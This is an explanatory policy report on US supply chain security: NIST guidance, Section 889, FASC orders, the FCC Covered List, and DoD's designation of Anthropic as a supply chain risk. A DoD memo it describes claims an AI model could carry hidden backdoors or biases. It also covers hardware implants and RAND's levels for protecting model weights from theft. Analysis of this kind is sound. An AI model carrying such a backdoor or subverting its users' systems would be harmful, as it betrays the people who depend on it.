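NIST published a draft of the guide in October 2024 and the final version on July 8, 2026. NIST (2026) describes the guide as setting out the minimum reasonable amount of research on a potential supplier. The 2024 draft covered only suppliers of information and communications technology, and in it NIST noted that a buyer could complete some categories entirely from public information. That makes the guide practical for a small purchasing office. A buyer can use public records to identify a supplier's foreign shareholders, but will rarely be able to detect an altered chip that way.

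### Following provenance from the text to the evidence

SR-4, the control on provenance, is an example of a general instruction that can produce evidence about a particular device. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SR-04* reproduces NIST's definition of provenance as "the chronology of the origin, development, ownership, location, and changes" to a system or component. A complete record for an accelerator would run from the design files through the foundry, packaging plant, server assembler and shipper to the latest repair.

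NIST SP 800-161 tells organizations to document provenance throughout a system's life, but most of its advice on how to do this concerns software. It recommends a software bill of materials, a digitally signed list of the components in a program, and warns buyers not to let it replace other checks. Such a list could identify the code in an accelerator's firmware, but not which plant packaged the chip or who had access to it there.

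Hardware buyers have to use the questionnaire instead. It asks the manufacturer for a bill of materials covering firmware, software, and all "logic-bearing" hardware, meaning parts that process or store data. It also asks whether the supplier has documents tracing part numbers to their manufacturers, buys only from original makers or licensed resellers, and has a documented chain of custody.

The buyer decides how thoroughly to check the supplier's answers. Boyens and colleagues allow it to rely on the supplier's self-assessment, carry out its own review or use a third party, and they recommend looking first for an established third-party assessment. A buyer could report that it had applied SR-4 after comparing the serial numbers in the supplier's custody logs with those on the devices it received, or after only filing a form on which the supplier had answered yes.

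myctrl.tools' *SR-4(3) Validate As Genuine And Not Altered*, another copy of NIST's text, describes an optional extension to the control, in which an organization checks that the device it received is genuine and unaltered. The suggested methods include tamper-evident stickers and side-channel analysis, which looks for anomalies in signals such as a chip's power use. They also include physically unclonable functions, which are circuits that turn tiny variations between chips into a kind of fingerprint. NIST leaves the organization to specify which methods it will use.

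Each method of checking hardware gives the buyer different evidence. An intact sticker is some evidence that nobody opened the box, provided the attacker could not obtain or copy the stickers. A valid digital signature on the firmware shows that the code came from whoever holds the maker's signing key. A matching fingerprint shows that the chip is the one the maker recorded at the factory. Comparing fingerprints would therefore reveal a substitution in transit, but not a circuit added before the maker took the fingerprint.

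A separate control, SR-11, requires organizations to have a policy for detecting counterfeits, keeping them out, and reporting any they find, according to CSF Tools' *SR-11*. Boyens and colleagues recommend scanning critical components for counterfeits and buying from authorized suppliers. But an authentic part can still be compromised, like the backdoored security chip described earlier.

SR-10, the control on inspection, comes closest to a search for implants. It calls on organizations to examine critical equipment for evidence of tampering and to write inspection requirements into their contracts. But SP 800-161 does not specify how many units to inspect, what instruments to use, or what result would count as a pass. A separate NIST practice guide on checking computers on delivery describes some of the method.

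### Whether agencies follow the advice

Risk management by the buyer depends on buyers carrying it out. In December 2020, GAO reported that none of the 23 civilian agencies it reviewed had fully adopted all seven basic practices drawn from NIST's guidance, and 14 had not fully adopted any. The practices included adopting an agency-wide strategy, reviewing potential suppliers, and checking for counterfeit or compromised products before using them. Only six agencies had adopted the most common practice. GAO made 145 recommendations.

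Several agencies said they were waiting for direction from the FASC. GAO did not accept this reason, because NIST had published its guidance in 2015 and the White House budget office had required agencies to manage these risks since 2016. A drawback of guidance that each agency must adapt for itself is that an agency can put off the work for years without anything visibly going wrong.

DoD did better when GAO assessed it against the same seven practices in May 2023, having fully implemented four and partly implemented three. It had more experience than most civilian agencies and more reason to worry about sabotage. But GAO assessed whether agencies had the practices in place, so an agency could score well without ever having found a tampered device, either because it had received none or because its checks were too weak to detect one.

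### Security levels for AI developers

AI developers are also buyers, and researchers have begun to work out how much protection they need. In May 2024 a team at RAND, a nonprofit research organization, proposed five security levels for protecting model weights from theft. Each level is meant to stop a stronger kind of attacker, from amateurs at the first level to the highest-priority operations of the most capable states at the fifth. The team treated supply chain attacks as one route to the weights, through the equipment a developer uses, the code it incorporates or the vendors who hold its information.

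Some of the measures RAND proposed for the highest level, such as isolated networks and physical limits on how much data can leave the building, would help even if an implant had already got in. An implant that could read the weights would have great difficulty sending them out, so these measures help a buyer who cannot tell which transceivers are compromised. They give less protection against sabotage, because an implant can corrupt calculations without sending any data out. RAND's levels address theft, so a developer worried about sabotage would need additional safeguards.

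The SL5 Task Force has since been working on what RAND's fifth security level would require in practice, including for the supply chain. Questionnaires are least useful at that level, because a state intelligence service could compromise a supplier without its knowledge, and the supplier would then answer honestly but incorrectly. RAND's levels also have no certifying body, so a developer that announces it has reached one is only certifying itself unless it invites someone to check.

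Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, directs DoD to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI technology it acquires. The framework must address tampering with AI systems and supply chain risks, including counterfeit parts. But Congress described the technology to protect mainly as source code, model weights, and the data and methods used in development. Accelerators and network gear matter because they could expose those things, and the section does not call for examining each chip.

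Congress also told DoD to build on existing programs such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which requires some defense contractors to get an outside assessment of how well they protect sensitive information. If DoD follows that model, an AI supplier could need an independent assessment where SP 800-161 would have let it assess itself. But the assessor would examine the supplier's own security, and a contractor with excellent security can still install a server that someone altered at the factory. Section 1513 set June 16, 2026 as the date for DoD to update Congress on its progress. The standards will bind suppliers only through DoD's purchasing rules and contracts.

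### What a completed assessment amounts to

At the end of an assessment under SP 800-161, an official decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The decision does not certify that the hardware is free of implants. It covers one organization's use of a product or supplier, so a second buyer cannot simply adopt it. It can cover individual devices only if the buyer chooses to record and inspect them by serial number.

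The evidence can range from a laboratory report to a form full of unsupported answers, and a reader has to open the file to find out which. The buyer does the checking and is independent of the supplier, but it can have its own reasons to be lenient, such as a deadline or the lack of an alternative source. Auditors such as GAO may later examine the buyer's procedures, but usually not the hardware.

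The main strength of risk management by the buyer, at least in principle, is that assessments stay current. Buyers are supposed to reassess their suppliers as circumstances change, and an agency that loses confidence in a product can stop using it without waiting for a certifier to act. That decision doesn't automatically protect other buyers, but an agency that discovers a serious threat can share what it knows through the Federal Acquisition Security Council (FASC), which can then recommend an order covering other agencies.

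## Section 889 and the Federal Acquisition Security Council, which bar suppliers from federal purchases

A buyer who follows NIST's advice can identify a serious risk, accept it and place the order anyway, but Congress has removed that choice for some suppliers. Section 889 names five companies, and section 5949 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2023 names three chipmakers. Officials can exclude other suppliers through an order that follows a FASC recommendation, or through an agency head's decision that applies only to that agency. The courts had barely considered the agency-head power until 2026, when DoD used it against Anthropic, an American AI developer.

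### Refusing to buy without proof

Supporters of exclusion argue that a government should not have to find an implant before it stops buying from a firm that a hostile state can compel. The House Intelligence Committee took this view of Huawei and ZTE in 2012. After investigating for nearly a year, it concluded that the government could not trust either company to be free of Chinese state influence and advised keeping their equipment out of government systems. The public version of its report relied mainly on the companies' ties to the state and their evasive answers, not on evidence of an altered device.

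An inspection cannot settle the question either, because the maker can usually send new firmware afterwards. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support state intelligence work and keep it secret. A Huawei engineer who has done nothing wrong so far could therefore be ordered to help next year and be unable to warn customers, and no laboratory test could detect that order in advance.

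Wrongly trusting a dishonest camera maker can hurt a government far more than wrongly excluding an honest one. The first mistake may expose every building where the cameras are installed, while the second means paying somewhat more for another brand. This reasoning is strongest for goods with many sellers and weaker for accelerators, which only a few companies make, because excluding one of them could leave the government without a comparable product.

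The government needs less proof to refuse to buy from a company than to fine or convict it, because nobody has a right to federal business. In 2018 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld a law that banned the Russian company Kaspersky's products from federal systems. The judges accepted that Congress was guarding against a risk, not punishing the company. A federal judge in Texas used similar reasoning in 2020 to reject Huawei's challenge to Section 889.

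This argument, like any check based on who made a product, depends on how well a firm's ties to a state predict tampering. A low standard of proof also makes it easier for officials to exclude a company for reasons unrelated to security, a concern that became central to the Anthropic litigation.

### Section 889: two bans and a self-declaration

Section 889 covers all telecommunications equipment made by Huawei and ZTE. It covers Hytera's two-way radios and Hikvision's and Dahua's security cameras only when they are used for public safety, the security of government buildings, the surveillance of critical infrastructure or other national security purposes. It also covers the subsidiaries and affiliates of all five companies. The Secretary of Defense can add other companies that he reasonably believes have ties to the Chinese government, after consulting the Director of National Intelligence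 or the director of the FBI. The FCC drew on the same law when it compiled its Covered List.

Part A, the ban on buying, applies when the listed equipment is a "substantial or essential component" of a system or is critical technology within it. The purchasing rules define such a component as one the system needs to work properly. Part A would stop an agency from buying a training cluster that depended on Huawei switches.

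Part B bars agencies from contracting with companies that use the equipment themselves. An AI developer that sold a chatbot to one agency could not connect its own training cluster with Huawei switches, even if it never used that cluster for government work. Few other purchasing rules extend this far into a company's private operations. But Part B applies only to the company that signs the contract. Contractors must pass the Part A ban down to their subcontractors, but not Part B, so a subcontractor could keep Huawei switches in its own offices.

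Congress exempted equipment that cannot route users' data or reveal its contents. It also exempted services that connect to another company's network, such as roaming, so a contractor's employee can make a call abroad without checking who built the local network. An agency head could waive the bans once for a contractor that gave a compelling reason, disclosed where it had the equipment and presented a plan to remove it. These waivers had to end by August 2021 for Part A and August 2022 for Part B. The Director of National Intelligence can still grant waivers in the interest of national security.

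The "reasonable inquiry" behind a contractor's answer requires no audit, so the contractor can comply by searching its purchase records and asking its staff, without physically inspecting its cameras or other equipment.

This works reasonably well for a Huawei router with Huawei's name on the invoice, but badly for rebranded goods. Hikvision and Dahua have made cameras that other companies sell under their own names, so a contractor's records may mention only the reseller. An honest contractor could search every file and still give the wrong answer. If it later discovers listed equipment while performing a contract, it must report the find within one business day and describe its remedy within ten. A contractor that knowingly lies can be liable under the False Claims Act, which penalizes fraud against the government. That liability discourages lying but doesn't help contractors identify rebranded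 equipment.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered an overhaul of the FAR. The rewritten rules gather the security bans into Part 40, where a single clause, 52.240-91, replaces the Section 889 clause, 52.204-25, and the clauses for FASCSA orders and several other prohibitions. Agencies began adopting the new text before formal rulemaking through "deviations", or authorized departures from the rulebook. A contractor may therefore find the ban under either number, depending on when and how the agency wrote the contract. In November 2026 *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, still directed contractors to the older clauses on FASCSA orders. The statute has not changed, so both bans apply whichever clause the contract uses.

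### Section 5949: the same idea for chips

Section 5949 applies the approach to semiconductors. It names Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest foundry, and two memory makers, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) and Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC). From December 23, 2027, agencies may not buy electronic products or services that include chips from these companies or their affiliates. Agencies can keep equipment they already own.

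Chips are much harder to trace than routers. SMIC makes chips that other companies sell under their own brands, so a small power-control chip on a server board may carry an American or European name and still be made by SMIC. The board's assembler may have bought it from a distributor that does not know which foundry made it. To trace a chip reliably, a contractor would need information from several tiers of suppliers, each of which may regard its choice of foundry as a trade secret.

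Congress recognized the difficulty and allowed contractors to rely on their suppliers' certifications without independent audits. A prime contractor's certification may therefore repeat a distributor's, which repeats a chip designer's. Only the designer and the foundry know firsthand whether the certification is true, and neither has to show anyone the production records.

The law gave the officials who write the FAR until December 2025 to issue regulations. In May 2024 they asked the public how contractors could trace the chips, but they had not issued a final rule when the deadline passed. The delay gives contractors less time to question their suppliers before the ban takes effect.

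### How the council excludes a supplier

Congress created the FASC because passing a new law for each risky supplier is slow. Its members come from the White House budget office, the General Services Administration (the government's central purchasing agency), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Defense and Commerce. The departments' members include officials from the FBI, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and NIST. Agencies must tell the council when they find a substantial supply chain risk, and companies can volunteer information.

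Under rules the council finalized in 2021, its members consider what data and systems a product can reach, where agencies use it, and whether a foreign government owns or influences the supplier. They also consider the integrity of the product and its supply chain, whether anyone can reduce the risk, and how credible the information is. A laboratory report of an implant would count heavily, but the rules do not require one.

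If the council recommends an order, it must notify the supplier, state the criteria it relied on, and disclose the information behind the recommendation as far as national security and law enforcement allow. The supplier has 30 days to respond. The Secretary of Homeland Security then decides whether to issue the order for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for DoD, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies. A supplier can challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. The judges review whether the decision was arbitrary, lacked support in the record, or violated the law or the Constitution, but they do not test the product.

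The first public order named Acronis, a Swiss maker of backup and security software. *Off the (Supply) Chain* (2025), an alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, reproduces the order's entry on SAM.gov, the government's contracting website. The Director of National Intelligence excluded Acronis and its affiliates from purchases by the intelligence agencies and ordered the removal of its products from their systems. The entry describes the order as indefinite and gives an active date of July 11, 2025, two months before the government created the public record.

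The entry gives no reason for the order. It refers to a notice that the government sent to Acronis and directs readers with access to an intelligence network to a further announcement there. Officials may have good reason not to say more, since explaining how they learned of a threat can expose an informant or an intercepted message. But outsiders cannot tell whether officials found malicious code, objected to somebody's ownership stake or feared a future demand from a foreign government. Because the order covers every Acronis product, outsiders also cannot tell which one, if any, prompted the concern.

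Contractors look for excluded products through the same kind of inquiry, again without an audit. According to Crowell & Moring, a contractor that finds one must notify the government within three business days and follow up within ten.

### When an agency acts alone

The law that created the council also gave every agency head the power, now in section 4713 of title 41 of the US Code, to exclude a supplier from the agency's own purchases of information technology without waiting for the council. DoD has an older power under section 3252 of title 10, enacted in 2010, which covers only national security systems such as intelligence networks, command systems and weapons. People often call any of these decisions a "supply chain risk designation", although the procedures differ.

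| | FASCSA order | Section 4713 | Section 3252 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | One of three officials, after the council's recommendation | The head of any agency | The Secretary of Defense |
| Purchases covered | Those of civilian, defense or intelligence agencies, depending on the official | The agency's own information technology | DoD's national security systems |
| Supplier's chance to object | 30 days before the decision | 30 days before the decision, unless the agency head finds an urgent national security need | None that the statute requires beforehand |
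| Court that hears a challenge | D.C. Circuit | D.C. Circuit | Federal district court |

Under sections 4713 and 3252, the official must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The official must also inform Congress.

### DoD's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic makes Claude, a family of large language models that generate text and can carry out tasks on a computer. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), DoD's security agency had granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. In July 2025, DoD gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

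That fall DoD wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its platform for AI tools, and asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the first and that the law had not caught up with what AI made possible in the second. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes DoD's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. The disagreement was therefore largely about whether a supplier could write such limits into a contract.

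On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept DoD's terms or be designated a supply chain risk. He also raised the possibility of invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply essential goods. Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced that he was directing the designation and that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. The formal letters reached the company on March 4. Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* (2026), a law firm's account, explains that one letter relied on section 3252 and the other on section 4713.

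Emil Michael, DoD's under secretary for research and engineering, set out the reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during military operations. He added that DoD would be relying on a black box that could contain hidden biases or backdoors. He argued that the risk grew when Anthropic insisted on its terms, sought a say in operational decisions, took the dispute to the press and questioned the use of Claude in an operation.

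The memo has a serious argument behind it. An army needs to know that a tool it plans around will work when a commander uses it, and testing cannot fully predict a language model's behavior. If the company that trains the model also objects to some lawful missions, DoD has reason to worry about what the company might build into the next version. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the Trump administration, defended the designation on similar grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He accepts that a company may criticize the government or turn down its business, but objects to a vendor keeping control over lawful military uses.

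Anthropic replied that it had no such control. It presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that once it delivers a model to DoD or a prime contractor, it cannot access the model, change it or shut it down. DoD and cloud providers test each new model before approving it. The two restrictions were contract terms that Anthropic could not enforce technically, and it could not see how DoD used Claude. Amodei had also told DoD before the designation that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

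### What the two courts decided

Anthropic sued on March 9 in both places that the statutes allowed, and the two courts reached opposite results.

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the section 3252 designation and both social media directives on March 26. She ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company. Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this as aimed at "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions" in a negotiation. She also cited the 2012 version of DoD Instruction 5200.44, which was also directed at hostile actors.

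Lin also found that DoD had not seriously considered milder measures, such as using ordinary procurement rules, and had given Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand. She held that the government violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public statements. As evidence, she cited a March 4 email, sent the day after the formal designation, in which Michael told Amodei that the two sides were "very close". The government conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic. Lin noted that DoD could still choose another AI vendor.

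The government's lawyers had already narrowed what the section 3252 designation meant in practice. According to Wiley, they told Lin's court in March that contractors could still use Claude in work for other customers. The designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general license to write software for a DoD national security system. That is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage, since tampered code could also reach the system that way.

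The D.C. Circuit, which heard the section 4713 case, refused on April 8 to suspend that designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court supervision of how DoD obtains AI during the war with Iran. The judges sped up the case but did not rule on the merits. At the argument on May 19, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao pressed Anthropic's lawyer on whether the court could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson called DoD's actions "spectacular overreach", according to Whitford's *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*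 (2026).

On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that Katsas, writing for the majority, found that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. The majority held that a supplier's motive does not matter under this wording. Katsas accepted that Lin could reasonably find no bad motive under the narrower language of section 3252.

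The government no longer claimed that Anthropic could alter its government model after delivery. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, which is critical of the ruling, the majority found it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The majority also accepted Hegseth's preference for a clean break over a slow review of each system that used Claude, and his finding that the matter was too urgent for advance notice.

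Henderson argued in dissent that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it and should cover only deliberately subversive or deceptive acts. Otherwise, she warned, the government could label any contractor a risk for enforcing lawful terms that officials disliked. National Law Review gives the examples of an online service that can cut off a customer for not paying and a developer that can send out updates.

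The statutes' wording explains why the two courts could define the risk differently, but not why they reached different factual findings about the same weeks of events. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism had led to the designations, while the D.C. Circuit found no causal connection and attributed the decision to the failed contract talks.

In late November 2026, the section 4713 designation was still in force, while Lin's injunction still blocked the one under section 3252. On October 13, Anthropic had asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the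 full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Contractors also face conflicting accounts of what DoD issued. In spring 2026 Wiley noted that the government had not issued an exclusion order against Anthropic through the FASCSA process. Yet National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* tells contractors to treat "the Anthropic FASCSA order" as an active requirement. The confusion is understandable because Section 4713 is part of FASCSA, but the designation was one department's decision about its own purchases.

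### What a designation shows about a product

DoD's designation shows that its secretary considered continued reliance on Anthropic an unacceptable risk, not that anyone secretly altered Claude. According to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael said in a television interview on November 20 that Anthropic was a risk because its terms of service ruled out things DoD needed, such as weapons development.

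The D.C. Circuit's reading could also apply to hardware. The maker of an accelerator normally controls its firmware and might limit the chip's speed or functions to comply with export rules. Even if the maker published the limit and built it into every unit, so that every chip matched its specification, an agency that wanted the missing function could still argue that the maker had manipulated the product. The resulting designation would not help someone searching for hardware implants, because the chip would contain no secret change.

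A designation can also follow from strong evidence of sabotage, and the public notice may look much the same. The Acronis order may or may not rest on such evidence. Outsiders know DoD's reasons in the Anthropic case only because the company sued and the government filed its record in open court. Without the reasons, a designation does little to help anyone decide whether to trust the same product for another purpose.

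The absence of a designation is even less informative, because the council does not examine every supplier. Officials may have investigated an unlisted company and found nothing, or they may never have investigated it.

### Exclusion as a certificate

Under Section 889, a contractor makes a precise claim that it does not supply or use certain equipment from certain companies. An inspector could in principle check this against a bill of materials and by walking through the building. A FASCSA order is based on a vaguer claim that a source or product poses a risk serious enough to justify exclusion. Neither is a claim that the remaining products are free of tampering.

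A permitted accelerator that someone altered in transit would pass under either program, because neither checks individual devices. The FASC could make an order more informative by limiting it to one product, but the Acronis order was broader.

Section 889 rests on what Congress believed about five companies in 2018. A FASCSA order may rest on much better evidence, because the council can draw on intelligence that no private laboratory has, but the public usually cannot see that evidence. In both cases, the evidence that a particular contractor complies is mainly the contractor's own records.

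Contractors attest to their own compliance, but officials independent of the supplier decide on exclusions. Those officials sometimes have a stake in the dispute. In the Anthropic case, the department that made the finding of risk had also failed to get the contract terms it wanted. The FASC's procedure guards better against bias, because officials from several agencies make the recommendation and the supplier can respond before anyone issues an order.

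Congress would have to amend Section 889 to remove any of the five companies it names, even if the company changed owners or moved its factories. FASCSA orders are easier to keep current. The official who issued an order must review it at least once a year and can rescind it. Contractors whose contracts include the relevant clause must check SAM.gov for new orders every three months.

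## The FCC Covered List, which bars equipment from the US market

A FASCSA order limits what agencies and their contractors buy, but a hospital or a private AI developer can still buy the same product. The Covered List affects all buyers, because the FCC refuses to authorize new models of listed equipment for import or sale. It does this through rules it wrote to prevent radio interference, and most of the checks in those rules still concern interference.

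### The case for control at market entry

In its July 2026 order, *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain*, the FCC argues that users cannot tell whether a device's chips come from a listed company, so the manufacturer should bear the cost of finding out. Applying NIST's approach to the whole market would leave that judgment to every household and small shop.

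Barring a device from the market also protects people who would never have bought it. A hacker can use an insecure router in one home to relay an attack on somebody else's network, and a household has little reason to pay more for a secure router to protect a distant water utility. Morrison Foerster notes that officials who wanted foreign-made routers on the Covered List cited three hacking campaigns that the US government attributes to China: Volt, Flax and Salt Typhoon.

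The list can also change quickly. Once national security officials make a determination, the FCC usually acts on it by the next business day, according to an analysis on Mondaq, which publishes law firms' commentary. The first public FASCSA order, by contrast, took almost seven years.

Finally, supporters want to move production to the United States. US inspectors can visit an American factory, and a foreign government would find it harder to give orders to its managers or cut off its output. A manufacturer that wants an exemption from the newer entries must also tell the US government who owns it and where its parts come from, which ordinary sales don't require.

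The point about households is the strongest of these, but the router attacks are an awkward example. The Justice Department said in January 2024 that most routers in one network used by Volt Typhoon were Cisco and Netgear models too old to receive security updates. The attackers exploited known weaknesses, so the makers' support for aging models mattered more than where the routers were made.

### From a security finding to a closed market

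The Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019, which became law in March 2020, requires the FCC to publish the Covered List. Entries must come from Section 889, where Congress named specific equipment, or from determinations by the Commerce Department, national security agencies, or interagency bodies with security expertise, such as the FASC. When a commenter urged the FCC to add the three chipmakers in section 5949, the FCC replied that it could not list anyone on its own initiative. It also cannot reject a qualifying determination, according to another commentary on Mondaq.

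For the recent entries, the White House convened an interagency committee, which wrote a determination defining the products and giving reasons. The FCC published each determination with its notice, so outsiders know more about these entries than about the Acronis order, which gave no public reason. But the reasons describe what an adversary could do with a category of product. A determination that inverters could allow remote access to the power supply does not show that anyone has found a compromised inverter.

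At first the list mainly stopped carriers from spending certain federal subsidies on listed equipment. Congress passed the Secure Equipment Act in November 2021, which directed the FCC to stop authorizing that equipment, and the FCC adopted the rules in 2022.

Those rules left older models on sale. In October 2025 the FCC created a process for barring further imports and sales of models it had already authorized, while letting owners keep their devices. In June 2026 it used the process against companies it had listed earlier, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a Washington think tank that favors tighter restrictions. The foundation points out that the order left out the Chinese drone makers DJI and Autel and all foreign-made routers.

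### Two routes to authorization

Nearly all electronics emit some radio energy, which can disturb other devices, so the FCC requires equipment authorization for most electronics. Devices that transmit on purpose, such as phones and Wi-Fi routers, generally need certification. The manufacturer sends a sample to an FCC-recognized laboratory and submits the results to a telecommunication certification body, a private firm that approves equipment on the FCC's behalf. An approved model receives an FCC ID and an entry in a public database.

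Products that emit radio energy only as a by-product, including much computing equipment, can usually use a procedure called the Supplier's Declaration of Conformity (SDoC). The manufacturer or importer arranges the tests, keeps the records and declares that the product complies. It sends nothing to the FCC in advance, and the FCC has only recently proposed a register of these products. Companies named on the Covered List cannot use this procedure.

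MRT Technology's *RF Measurement Report* (2023) is an example of what a laboratory produces. Engineers in Suzhou, China, spent about a month testing a device that transmits video and data, then reported in 59 pages that it complied with the FCC's rule for that type of transmitter, which limits properties such as output power and stray emissions. A device with an implant could pass if its transmitter stayed within those limits. The results also "relate only to the samples tested," according to the report.

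The applicant itself certifies that the equipment is not covered, states whether it is a listed company or an affiliate of one, and names an agent in the United States who can receive legal papers. According to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, manufacturers do not have to disclose who made every component that has no radio function.

If an applicant lies, the FCC can revoke the authorization through a shortened procedure, but it may learn of the lie only after approval. In February 2025, it ordered Luminys Systems to explain why the company should keep an authorization that the agency alleged was based on false statements about whether the equipment was prohibited. Almost a year later, officials withdrew the letters that had set aside the company's grants (FCC, *Luminys Systems Corporation*, 2026).

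### From five companies to whole categories

The FCC has widened its restrictions both by adding entries to the list and by changing how it applies them:

| Date | What the FCC restricted | What the restriction depends on |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Equipment from Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua | The company |
| 2022 and 2024 | Kaspersky products; services from four Chinese telecommunications groups | The company |
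| October 2025 | Devices that contain a listed company's modular transmitter | The maker of the component |
| December 2025 | Foreign-produced drones and critical drone components; equipment from DJI and Autel | The place of production; for DJI and Autel, the company |
| March 2026 | Foreign-produced consumer routers | The place of production |
| July 2026 | Foreign-produced power inverters and advanced robots | The place of production |
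| October 2026 | Devices that contain a listed company's logic-bearing components | The maker of the component |

As in Section 889, the entries for Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua cover equipment only for certain uses, such as guarding critical infrastructure. A camera maker can't control where each camera ends up, so the FCC refuses to authorize any of this equipment until it approves the company's plan to prevent prohibited sales. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit called the FCC's definition of critical infrastructure "unjustifiably broad," and the agency adopted a new one in July 2026.

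The newer categories are narrower than their names suggest. "Routers" means consumer-grade devices intended mainly for homes, which leaves out data center switches. The robot entry covers mobile, networked machines weighing more than 4.4 pounds that can navigate at least partly by themselves, but not robots fixed to a factory floor.

Officials decide whether a product is "foreign-produced" using a test from the Buy American rules for government purchases. According to Morrison Foerster, a product counts as domestic if it is manufactured in the United States and domestic components account for more than 65 percent of the cost. The purchasing rules waive the cost requirement for most off-the-shelf commercial goods. A product designed by Americans but assembled abroad is foreign-produced, whether the factory is in China or Canada.

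The test measures the cost of parts, which is a poor guide to security. Suppose a US factory builds a router from $100 worth of parts. It could buy the case, power supply and circuit board from American suppliers for $70, and a $3 chip with its own firmware from almost anywhere. The router would count as domestic, although an attacker would be far more interested in the chip than in the case. DoD's August revision of the inverter entry went further and exempted inverters that qualify for a federal tax credit for domestic manufacturing.

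### Components inside other companies' products

Before October 2025, a manufacturer could put a Huawei radio in a product and sell it under another brand. The FCC first closed this gap for modular transmitters, which are ready-made radio units built into larger devices. It also clarified when a listed company counts as a product's producer, to keep companies from avoiding the rules by relabeling products.

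The July 2026 order, in force since October 13, extends the restriction to "logic-bearing" hardware. If the FCC would refuse a device made entirely by a listed company, it also refuses that device from any other maker when it contains one of the listed company's logic-bearing components.

A component is logic-bearing if it uses digital techniques and timing signals faster than 9,000 cycles per second, the bottom of the range that the FCC regulates. The definition also covers parts that use radio-frequency energy to process data. It excludes bare battery cells but probably includes the electronics that manage a battery. The FCC gives baseboard management controllers as an example of parts that need logic to work. The think-tank scholars David Feith and Michael Sobolik told the FCC that hidden components pose particular risks in data centers.

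The FCC based its technical argument on the fact that a chip can run its own firmware beneath the device's operating system, where antivirus programs and firewalls generally cannot detect changes. A change in the silicon may also last as long as the device. The FCC agreed with Chris McGuire, another commenter, that "[a] single actor anywhere in the design or fabrication chain can introduce the defect."

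McGuire's point is persuasive, but if one person at any stage can compromise a chip, then chips from unlisted companies are also a concern, and the rule doesn't cover them. The FCC declined to bar components from every company under a foreign adversary's control, citing a lack of evidence and practical difficulties. It also left out software and firmware for now, because few commenters had made the case for including them and enforcement would be hard. A manufacturer could therefore run a listed company's firmware on another company's chip without breaking the new rule, even though firmware is usually easier to alter than silicon.

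### The first refusals

On October 22, 2026, the FCC announced that it had stopped a dashboard camera and a wireless video transmitter from reaching the market because they contained a chip from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary. The agency did not identify the products. The Vanguard USA's *FCC blocks two devices over Huawei unit HiSilicon's chip* cites The Verge in identifying the chip as the Hi3516CV610, a processor for security cameras and similar devices. The chip's AI features can recognize people, pets and parcels, according to Tom's Hardware's *FCC issues first bans under new chip-level rule*.

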